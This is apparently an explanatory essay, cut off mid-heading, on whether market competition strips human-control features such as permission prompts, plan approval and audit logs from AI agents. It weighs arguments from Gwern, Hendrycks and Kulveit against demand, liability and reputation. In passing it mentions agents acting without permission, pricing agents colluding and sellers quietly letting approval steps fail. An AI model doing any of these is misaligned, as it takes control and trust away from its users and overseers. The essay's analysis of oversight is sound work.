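# Do competitive markets preserve or remove human control in AI products?

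## Human-control features in AI products and how a market can select against them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. The companies that sell agents decide how much of that work a customer sees, approves and can stop. A human-control feature is a behaviour or interface element of an AI product that keeps its user informed and able to make decisions, stop the product or correct it. These features take up the user's time, so a rival can offer a faster product by leaving them out. People who study AI and markets disagree about whether competition will remove these features or give companies reasons to keep them.

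Microsoft sells a Payables Agent for its Business Central accounting software. When a supplier emails an invoice, the agent reads it, matches it to a known vendor and an accounting code, and drafts the entry. A person must review and approve every draft before it goes into the books. The agent does most of the work alone, but according to Microsoft's user guide, *Supervise agent activities*, it pauses when it needs information or approval, and the user can stop a task. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the market-research firm Forrester, describes other companies that already let AI do some accounts-payable work from start to finish with minimal human intervention.

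If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 400 invoices a month, the review takes about thirteen hours, and some suppliers wait over a weekend for approval. But the clerk may notice that the bank account on a familiar supplier's invoice has changed, which can be a sign of fraud.

Users can keep some control over an agent's purchases without approving each one. Google has launched a protocol for purchases by agents, AP2, with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets a user either approve the exact basket and payment or approve limits in advance, within which the agent can complete and sign a purchase itself. Both modes produce signed authorisations and receipts that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. Developers can therefore use AP2 whether or not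 their product asks the user to confirm each purchase.

### What the features are

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had published about them by the end of 2025. They read documentation and tried some interfaces but ran no tests of behaviour, so their counts show what companies document. The features at issue here are these:

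- Permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one specific action before the agent takes it. Three of the indexed agents, all tools for developers, ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.
- Plan approval. The user sees the whole intended sequence of steps and can edit it before anything happens.
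- Clarifying questions, for example which of two departments should bear the cost of an invoice.
- Options instead of a verdict. If a supplier has billed for goods that never arrived, the agent can set out the possible responses and leave the choice to the clerk, or it can settle on one itself.
- Explanations of what the agent did and why. Ten of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions along with their reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning.
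- Interruption and undo. Twenty agents document a way to pause or stop them. Four document none, although they run autonomously, and on some business platforms the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.
- Logs. A good log serves as an audit trail: a record of what a system did, when, and on whose authority, kept so that others can check it. The Payables Agent attributes each of its actions to a separate agent user for this purpose.

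A permission prompt takes some of the user's attention every time it appears, while a log takes almost none until something goes wrong. If competition does erode human control, it would probably affect prompts and questions long before logs.

### Training, settings and defaults

Some human-control features are trained into the model, and others are built into the software around it. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations by constructing such situations and reinforcing the choice to ask. In the software, users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked, and they can change this setting in seconds.

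A buyer can look up an agent's settings but has to watch it work to learn its dispositions, such as how readily it asks questions, and only the developer can change those through retraining. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a change to one model's dispositions could alter many companies' products at once.

How much control users keep does not follow automatically from how capable the model is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) hold the model, the tools and the request fixed and vary only the user's role. As an operator, the user drives the work and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the plan with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck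 or needs consent to a consequential action. An observer has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A seller whose product stops asking for the user's input has therefore made a choice, even if the change came with a better model.

The choice is often a default, the setting a product uses unless the customer changes it. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires human approval by default for its Breeze agents. But Staufer and colleagues note that an agent that starts automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. A customer who looked only at the default would overestimate how often a person reviews the work.

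Defaults also shape habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the approval-based default in its coding agent, Claude Code, pushes new users towards approving actions one by one. It describes an agent's autonomy in use as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Usage figures are therefore hard to interpret as evidence of what people want, since the same people might behave differently under another default.

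### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control over an AI product when it gives them the authority to approve, refuse or stop. Control is effective when that person also understands what is happening, has time to consider it and can change the result. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that people need skills, information and engagement to use their authority, and that a system that handles a whole task can leave them participating in name only. A clerk who clicks "approve" on 400 invoices without seeing the purchase orders has only formal control. The same clerk would have effective control if given the orders, a warning about changed bank details and an hour to review the exceptions, and might need fewer clicks.

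More approval prompts may weaken human control. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that consult the user mainly for approval. Anthropic addressed this in Claude Code with Plan Mode, which lets the user review and edit the whole plan at the start and still step in later.

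People can supervise an agent by approving every action, or by watching it work and keeping the power to intervene. Anthropic favours the second approach, partly because experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. It advises governments against requiring a human to approve every action. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, which makes watching a coding agent more practical than watching one that does legal or medical work.

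Whether monitoring is enough also depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If an agent miscodes an invoice, someone can correct the entry next week, but if it sends money to a fraudster, the person watching may notice only after the money has gone. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of agent actions from its business traffic and estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that estimate is right, monitoring could cover most of what agents do, and the case for having an agent ask before it acts is strongest for the small remainder.

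Users can also lose control more slowly, to an agent that does exactly what they want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that following a person's intentions differs from preserving their capacity to choose later, because the system's advice can reshape those intentions. In one of the paper's simulations, an AI system nudges the value of different choices until the simulated person would pick only one. The simulations are simple and the paper is concerned with superhuman systems, so this is weak evidence about accounting software. The paper's discussion of the extra computation needed to protect people's agency, which it calls an "alignment tax", is more directly relevant. It accepts the objection that this computation would make AI slower and more expensive, and says it has no solution.

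### Four channels of selection

Competitive selection is the process by which products with some traits gain market share and products with others lose it, whether or not anyone intends the result. It requires products to differ, and AI products do differ in their human-control features. Staufer and colleagues contrast OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, with Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that proceeds on its own once the user has started it. Their index has no data on whether either company gained customers because of this design choice. Selection could affect human-control features through four channels.

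The most obvious way a market can select against human control is through customers' choices. A finance manager tries two invoice agents for a month, finds that one clears the queue by noon while the other leaves sixty drafts waiting for review, and buys the faster one. The same manager might choose the slower one after a fraudulent payment. Much depends on which problems are visible during the trial, because delay shows up every day, while an error that review would have caught may not occur for a year.

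Sellers also change defaults in products that people already use. A company can see how many customers abandon a task at a permission prompt and how many approve without reading. If many do either, it has reason to ask less often, and customers who never open the settings menu get the new default without choosing it. The change need not reduce control. A seller could respond to ignored prompts by asking customers to approve a whole plan, or by asking only about payments above a certain sum.

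The third way a market can select against human-control features is through training. Developers collect users' ratings of a model's answers and train later versions to produce more of what scored well. If users rate an assistant lower for replying with a question and higher for giving a confident verdict, the next version will tend to ask less, even if no manager decides that it should. A developer can counter this, as Anthropic does when it rewards Claude for pausing, but must accept lower ratings wherever users find the questions annoying.

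Finally, selection can act on the customers themselves. Two wholesalers may each be content with their invoice software, but if the one whose software has no human review pays faster, wins better terms from suppliers and expands, its way of working becomes more common. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of pressure to put firms that maintain strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. The pressure can operate even if no customer switches products. It can also work against careless firms, since a wholesaler that keeps paying fraudulent invoices will not grow for long.

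Through all of these channels, the market responds to harms and benefits that reach the people who choose, sell or rate products or grow companies. It does not respond to externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and seller. For example, if an unsupervised agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the unpaid supplier may have to borrow to cover its wages. The customer and the software company had no reason to consider that cost when they agreed to skip the review. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, can make them bear some of it.

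User control over AI products does not remove externalities. Trivedi and colleagues imagine rival reservation agents in San Francisco in 2027 that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, until fully booked restaurants stand partly empty. This could happen even if the users approved every booking.

### Where the positions part

One view is that competition removes human-control features because they slow products down, so companies that keep them lose customers to companies that do not. Another is that customer demand, liability for harm and concern for reputation keep the features in place. A third is that the result depends on whether buyers can tell real controls from ones that only appear to work, since a seller gains little by providing real control that its customers cannot recognize.

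Trivedi and colleagues address a related dispute over whether competitive pressure makes AI systems cooperative without deliberate design. They accept that it can when parties deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, bad conduct damages a reputation, and externalities stay manageable. They argue that AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions, and cite pricing agents that settle on prices above the competitive level. Those examples involve collusion between sellers and are little evidence about approval steps, but the conditions apply to those too. The first two hold fairly well for a finance department that renews its software contract every year, but not for someone who tries a free browser agent once.

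The disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can help to answer:

- How much does human review cost, and how often does it prevent a loss larger than that cost?
- Do people keep approval steps switched on after months of use, and do they still read them?
- Will people pay, or accept a slower or worse result, for the power to decide or adjust?
- Do users give higher ratings to assistants that decide for them? If so, training on ratings works against control even among people who say they value it.
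- Can a buyer find out whether a control feature works? Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.
- Did carmakers sell safety features before the law required them, and does liability lead them to keep the driver of an automated car in effective control or merely in formal control?
- Do corporate purchasers and regulators insist on approval steps and audit trails?
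- Do developers lose business when their AI acts without permission?

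## The case that competition removes human control

Some writers on AI expect competition to remove human-control features even when developers and customers say they value them. They reason that the delay from human review matters more as AI systems improve, until firms that drop it overtake those that keep it. This could happen even if developers are careful and AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

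### Tools and agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be made safer by having it work as a tool like Google Maps, which calculates the best action and displays it so that a person can decide what to do. An agent would carry out the action itself. In an early form of the argument that competition removes human control, Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in a competitive market because they would be less valuable to users and less intelligent.

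The economic half of the reply relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast.

The same calculation works for invoices. Suppose an agent takes two minutes to draft an entry and a clerk takes two minutes to check it. Removing the clerk doubles the speed. If a better model drafts the entry in six seconds and the clerk still takes two minutes, removing the clerk makes the process 21 times faster.

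The value of that gain depends on the market. A trading firm that reacts half as fast as its rivals may make no money, while a wholesaler with 30 days to pay a bill saves the clerk's wages but gains little else by posting it two minutes sooner. Sellers can also shorten review without removing it. If the clerk checked only one invoice in twenty, such as those with new bank details, review would add an average of six seconds per invoice, and removing it would no more than double the speed.

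Gwern also expects human reviewers to stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs play as teams. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but players later mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because a person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Chess suits this argument unusually well because the program has complete information about the board, whereas an accounting agent may lack facts the clerk has, such as whether the goods arrived.

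Gwern thinks that customers want to be at their destination, and that good advice about the route is only a substitute. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly says that AI companies are working on agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

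The other half of the reply is that agents should also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave as a tool by only reporting its findings, so with enough experience to learn when action is unhelpful, it should match the tool everywhere and beat it wherever action helps. Gwern's larger claim is that taking actions improves learning. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard problem and what to look up. In one simplified learning problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε grows with log(1/ε) if the system picks its own examples, and with 1/ε if it cannot. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is very roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

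This explains why developers build agents, but it has little bearing on permission prompts. An agent can choose its own data, searches and computations and still ask a clerk before it pays a supplier. The case against human-control features therefore rests mainly on time and cost. An earlier post with a similar title, *Tools want to become agents*, argues separately that a capable tool asked for the best plan would often recommend turning itself into an agent. This would be a problem even if there were only one AI company.

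### Selection without a decision

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a more general argument. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to products. AI systems differ, developers build new versions from old ones and imitate successful rivals, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

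Hendrycks also describes how oversight could disappear inside a single firm. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm removes the checks to be more efficient. It starts to give the AI vaguer instructions, such as to design a new marketing campaign based on past successes, along with access to bank accounts and control over other AI systems. Each step looks reasonable given the AI's record so far.

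However, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a clerk reviews 400 invoices a month for a year and finds no serious errors, that is 4,800 invoices, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a serious error in one out of 1,600. A clerk who has stopped reading the invoices will also find no errors, and Gwern notes that people check a system less the more they trust it. Hendrycks may therefore be right that firms will drop the review, even where doing so is a mistake.

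Hendrycks's historical evidence is about transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models learned skills that their developers discovered only after release. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. This history supports his case on transparency, but it is weaker evidence about approval steps, because a developer can add a permission prompt to a model that nobody fully understands.

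Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to firms that use AI. They expect AI systems eventually to make faster and better decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, so firms with strict human oversight could become entirely uncompetitive. They add that employing people brings wage rules, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, which could make oversight hard to restore. For example, a wholesaler that has trained no bookkeepers for five years cannot bring back competent review just by changing a setting. This is a prediction from incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how large a disadvantage firms with strict oversight would face.

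The blogger Zvi says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people and organisations that refuse to let AI systems act autonomously will lose to those that allow it, so only active coordination could prevent the shift. He thinks their paper leaves this premise implicit. He doubts that a law requiring human oversight would be enough, because reviewers who know that they are the bottleneck, and that they could lose their jobs for arguing with the AI, have little reason to object.

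In a response Zvi quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen sees no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, and thinks lasting checks and balances are more likely. Zvi replies that the argument does not depend on collusion, because rivalry between the owners of obedient AI systems is enough to remove human control. This seems right for ordinary business software. Two wholesalers can each stop reviewing invoices to keep up with the other, without they or their AI agents conspiring with anyone.

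### The arithmetic of selection

A small calculation shows how fast such a process could work. Suppose that products with human control grow each quarter by a factor *r* relative to their rivals. The odds that a buyer chooses one, meaning the share of products with human control divided by the share of products without it, then change by the same factor:

odds after *n* quarters = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

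share = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

At a 90% share, the odds are 9. If *r* is 0.9, the odds fall to about 1.09 after 20 quarters (a 52% share) and about 0.13 after 40 quarters (a 12% share). Products with human control lose only one percentage point of share in the first quarter, which a seller could easily dismiss as noise, but about 2.6 points a quarter once their share has fallen to half.

Now suppose that 30% of buyers refuse to give up human control and the rest behave as before. The share falls to 60% after 20 quarters and 36% after 40, and eventually settles at 30%. Other assumptions give very different results:

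| Assumption | Start | 10 quarters | 20 quarters | 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9, all buyers may switch | 90% | 76% | 52% | 12% |
| *r* = 0.9, 30% of buyers refuse to switch | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| *r* = 0.9 for 8 quarters, then 1 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| *r* = 0.99, all buyers may switch | 90% | 89% | 88% | 86% |

The value of 0.9 is an assumption chosen to make the process easy to see, not an estimate. If the disadvantage were 1% a quarter instead of 10%, ten years of competition would barely change the market, so the argument holds only if the disadvantage is large.

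The calculation also leaves out changes within each product. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One part comes from successful variants becoming more common. For a share *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − 1) ÷ (*pr* + 1 − *p*), which is what the table tracks. The other part comes from the variants themselves changing between versions, as when a seller switches off prompts by default or trains a model on user ratings that are lower when it asks questions. A dominant seller could remove or restore human control in most of the market with one update, even if no customers switched to a rival.

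### What the argument assumes

The share will keep falling only if the performance gap lasts. Gwern expects it to last because models get faster and people do not. But the gap also depends on how often review prevents a loss larger than its cost, and on how a product uses its reviewers' time, as in the example of checking one invoice in twenty. If review saves enough money, *r* rises above 1 and the share under human control grows instead.

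The argument also assumes that buyers can switch and are willing to. If 30% of buyers refused, the decline in the calculation would stop, provided that some seller still found them worth serving and that they remained 30% of the market. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that their share would hold, writing that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced. If the firms that insist on review grew 1% more slowly each quarter than other firms, their market share would fall from 30% to 22% in ten years, even if all of them continued to require review.

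Finally, the harm from removing control must fall mostly on people other than the buyer, or be rare enough for the buyer to overlook. Hendrycks imagines firms that replace the instruction "don't break the law" with one that allows lawbreaking whenever the fines are smaller than the profits. Liability would change such a firm's choice only if the expected payments exceeded the gain. A firm may remove human control even when it bears the harm itself. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost money through its own automated trading. He finds the episode unsurprising, because no firm in that business could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable.

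Market power is an obvious objection to the assumption about switching. A company without close rivals can afford a feature that costs it some sales, and nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on models from three companies. Hendrycks describes an extreme case in which a fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly every AI agent in the world. He considers this highly improbable. It requires both a lasting lead and good intentions, since a monopolist that can afford approval steps may still earn more without them.

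Hendrycks uses the history of web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and it suggests one reply to the objection. Microsoft used its monopoly to favour Internet Explorer, which some websites required and users could not remove. People left it anyway as it fell behind, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. This shows that market power does not protect a worse product for ever. But people left partly because of Internet Explorer's reputation for being vulnerable to security threats, so in this case competition also worked against a safety defect that users had heard about.

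A better reply is that a seller's market power does not protect its customers from their own competitors. A monopolist that supplies invoice software to fifty rival wholesalers will still get requests from those that want to pay faster. It can refuse them and keep their business for a while, so human-control features can last longer. Zvi similarly argues that society as a whole now has a lot of surplus it can sacrifice, but he expects AI to make competition much fiercer.

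### Breeding and natural selection

Hendrycks also concludes from his three conditions that selection will favour selfish AI systems, which spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute this. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They consider AI systems domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

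The comparison is a good answer to the claim about selfishness, but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep control. Breeders get the traits they want, so if buyers want an agent that finishes the job without asking, sellers will breed for that, even without blind evolution. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all push for AI systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of being annoyingly cautious. But an obedient agent can still leave its user with little control. If a manager tells it to clear the invoice queue, it can obey perfectly without showing anyone a draft.

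Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend a more worried view by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. In an earlier passage that Boudry quotes, they object that many parties do the selecting. A developer may select for docility, while platforms select for engagement and markets favor fast release over safety. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops independently without the process becoming blind, and that selectors with different preferences are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. That answer depends on selectors having different preferences. If most buyers dislike waiting for approvals, thousands of independent choices will push products in the same direction.

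Lewontin's conditions also don't specify how strong selection is. Rana and Singh (2026) raise a similar problem for the wider debate in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on the difference between breeding and open evolution. For human-control features, the quantities to measure would be *r* and how often sellers change their own defaults.

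The biological comparison is least helpful on permanence, because an extinct species does not come back, while a seller can restore a permission prompt in the next update if customers, courts or regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies also borrow freely from one another, which lets a successful approval design spread between unrelated products. Firms cannot as quickly replace the people who know the work well enough to review it.

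## The case that demand, liability and reputation preserve human control

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market before their rivals, but they do not usually abandon safety to do it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Companies still race, but these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept. If the same pressures apply to AI companies, competition may leave human-control features in place or even reward them.

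Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, since employees and investors often care about harm too, but the assumption is close to a worst case. Even a company like that has reason to invest in safety if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

They also argue that these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot inspect a model, developers struggle to predict its failures, much of the harm falls on third parties, and companies can move abroad to escape a national law. The paper is therefore better evidence that these pressures exist than that they are strong. Its subject is also broader, including steps such as longer testing or delayed release, which cost far more than a permission prompt.

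### Demand from buyers who pay for mistakes

The simplest reason to expect human control to last is that many buyers lose money when an agent makes a mistake. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines the full price of a product as its market price plus the accident losses the buyer expects to bear. If buyers can see how risky each product is, they choose the one with the lowest full price, and sellers take the right amount of care even if no law requires it.

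For an invoice agent, the full price should also include the clerk's time. Take a wholesaler with the same 400 invoices a month and two minutes of checking for each, and suppose its clerk earns $30 an hour. The subscription and the losses in this table are invented:

| Monthly cost | No review | Review of every invoice | Review of the riskiest one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $200 | $200 | $200 |
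| Clerk's time | $0 | $400 | $20 |
| Expected losses | $300 | $50 | $100 |
| Full price | $500 | $650 | $320 |

A seller that insisted on full review would lose the wholesaler to a seller that offered no review, as the case for removal predicts. But both would lose to a seller that asked for approval of only the riskiest invoices. The wholesaler would then approve 380 fewer invoices a month and still keep most of the protection, so a fall in approvals does not by itself show that the market has removed human control.

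Demand preserves the remaining approvals only while mistakes are expensive. Selective review prevents two-thirds of the losses in this example, so it stops paying for itself once better models bring losses without review below $30 a month. Losses may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes, though, because a wholesaler that trusts its agent may also let it handle larger payments, so each mistake costs more.

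Buyers may also want control because they can't say in advance exactly what they want. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, which are easy to explain to an agent. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety, layout, style and resale value, and small errors in describing these preferences can lead to a bad choice. An agent that shows a buyer several houses and asks which is best should therefore do better than one that makes an offer without asking. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must learn when to act and when to defer to the user, partly to preserve trust.

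However, Shahidi and colleagues describe demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people use an agent for the result and get no satisfaction from watching it compile a price list. On this view, people will pay for an agent that asks questions or seeks approval if this improves the result, but not for the experience of being in charge. They also say it is unclear how much people will pay for agents.

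If demand preserves human control, approval steps should last longest in products whose buyers suffer from the agent's errors and can trace those errors to it. The steps should be most common for payments, deletions and choices that are hard to specify. Demand does much less to protect third parties, such as a supplier whom someone else's agent fails to pay.

### Liability for harm to other people

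How well liability protects that supplier depends partly on when a company has to pay. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about an unattended barge.

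In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor readjusted the lines on a row of barges, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the previous evening, so nobody was there to notice the leak. The *Anna C* spilled its cargo of flour and sank.

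Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the loss if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours and so had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The court did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

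The missing precaution was a human overseer, which makes the case unusually close to the dispute about AI agents. The rule also calls for more supervision when the risk is greater. Hand noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, which suggests that AI agents need more supervision for large payments than for routine bookkeeping. The court also gave weight to effective control rather than formal control. It did not blame the attendant's absence for the barges breaking loose, because the tug's workers would have ignored any protest he made. It blamed his absence only for the sinking, which he could have prevented.

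Suppose checking a supplier's changed bank details costs $1 of a clerk's time, one change in 500 is fraudulent, and the average fraud costs $10,000. The expected loss per change is $20, so checking is worthwhile if the clerk would catch at least one fraud in twenty, and a company that skipped the check could be negligent. If the details are unchanged and the expected loss is two cents, Hand's rule does not require a check.

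Whether the software company or its customer should pay is a separate question. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was uncertain who would be liable when autonomous systems harm the public. Makers of automated cars also face this problem.

Even a clear rule can leave companies with too little reason to be careful. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a company compares the cost of care with what it expects to pay after an accident:

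expected payment = chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

A start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that could cause a $20 million loss. If victims sue half the time, the start-up expects to pay $1 million per accident, or 5% of the harm, so it will rationally skip a precaution that costs 10% of the loss it would prevent.

Victims often do not sue when harm is spread over many people or hard to trace. The harm from the phantom restaurant bookings that Trivedi and colleagues imagine would be both, since each restaurant would lose a little to agents it might not be able to identify. Companies may also underestimate the risk. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether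 victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Courts can make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by raising damages in the cases they do hear. If a company pays in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore its incentive to prevent harm, as Shavell explains. Higher damages do not help if the company cannot pay them. Regulation can help in that case because it applies regardless of the company's assets, but a regulator usually knows less than the company about the risks of each product. Shavell finds that liability and regulation generally work best together unless the incentives from liability are very weak. For example, regulators could require AI products to get a person's approval for any payment above a certain sum, while the threat of lawsuits leads companies with riskier products to do more than the rules require.

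Liability also depends on which precautions a court can observe. A court cannot easily find out how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, so a standard of care cannot easily include it. A log can show that a clerk clicked "approve" but not that she read the invoice. A negligence rule may therefore encourage software companies to add approval steps that look good in court. Strict liability gives them more reason to care whether the steps work, because they must pay for harm even if their logs are in order.

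Mistakes by courts can also make companies too cautious. Shavell shows that companies may take more care than required if they fear that a court will underestimate the care they took. For an AI company, this could mean adding more permission prompts than users can read.

If liability preserves human control, we would expect approval steps and logs to be strongest where identifiable victims can sue companies able to pay. We would expect small companies with few assets to do less unless they carry insurance. We would also expect companies to change their products in response to a new law before many cases reach court.

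### Reputation and the cost of breaking a promise

A seller that openly removes an approval step risks losing the customers who wanted it. A seller can also keep advertising the step while letting it become unreliable. For example, it might promise that its agent will always stop for approval when a supplier's bank details change, then save money by no longer testing that the agent stops. Reputation matters most for this kind of promise, which customers cannot check before they buy.

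Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assume that managers care only about maximising wealth, not about honesty. Their main result is that a seller may cheat even if every customer would find out and leave. At the perfectly competitive price, the seller earns no more on future sales than it could earn elsewhere, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Customers who understand this will not pay for high quality, so honest sellers cannot offer it.

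A higher price solves the problem by giving the seller future profits to protect. In a simplified version, a seller earns a margin *m* per customer each year above the cost of honest service. It can save *s* by cutting quality, but each year there is a chance *q* that customers find out and leave for good. The interest rate is *r*, which is unrelated to the growth factor in the arithmetic of selection.

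If the seller cheats for one year, it gains *s*. With probability *q*, it then loses *m* in every later year, a stream of income worth *m*/*r* today. It stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × *m*/*r* ≥ *s*

*m* ≥ *r* × *s*/*q*

The minimum margin is the same for a seller that plans to cheat every year until customers find out. It follows from comparing the value of honesty to the seller, *m*(1 + *r*)/*r*, with the value of cheating, (*m* + *s*)(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *q*). In Klein and Leffler's own model, customers always find out after one period, and a cheating seller can increase its output. They note that the necessary premium is higher when information spreads imperfectly.

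If the interest rate is 10% and cheating saves the seller $10 per customer, the seller needs a margin of only $1 when customers are certain to find out within a year, but $20 when the chance is 5%. The mechanism therefore weakens quickly as failures become harder to notice, and it is weaker still for goods whose quality stays hidden even after use.

An audit trail can lower the necessary margin. If better logs raise the chance of detection from 5% to 50%, the margin falls from $20 to $2. A seller that keeps its promises benefits from letting customers inspect its logs, because it can then earn their trust while charging less.

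Under this condition, competition can also weaken human control as well as protect it. It lets customers switch to another seller, but it also reduces the margin a seller loses when they leave. If rivals push the margin down to $5, the promise holds only if the chance of detection is at least 20%.

High margins normally attract new sellers, who compete those margins away. Klein and Leffler argue that companies instead compete by spending on advertising and other assets that would lose their value if customers left. A company that cheats its customers forfeits that investment, so an expensive brand can act as a bond. This gives buyers some reason to trust a well-known software company more than an anonymous one with the same product description.

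Reputation also depends on customers knowing whom to blame. Klein and Leffler note that if customers cannot identify the maker of a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. That may be a problem for invoice agents that run on another company's model. After a fraudulent payment, the customer may not know whether the model ignored the changed bank account or the agent's software never showed it to the model.

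A seller whose agent acts without permission should lose future sales once customers hear about it, and this can be checked against the incidents of 2026. Reputation should therefore protect human control most in products with repeat customers, recognizable sellers and good profit margins. Cheap products that people use once should have the least reliable controls.

### A race to the top

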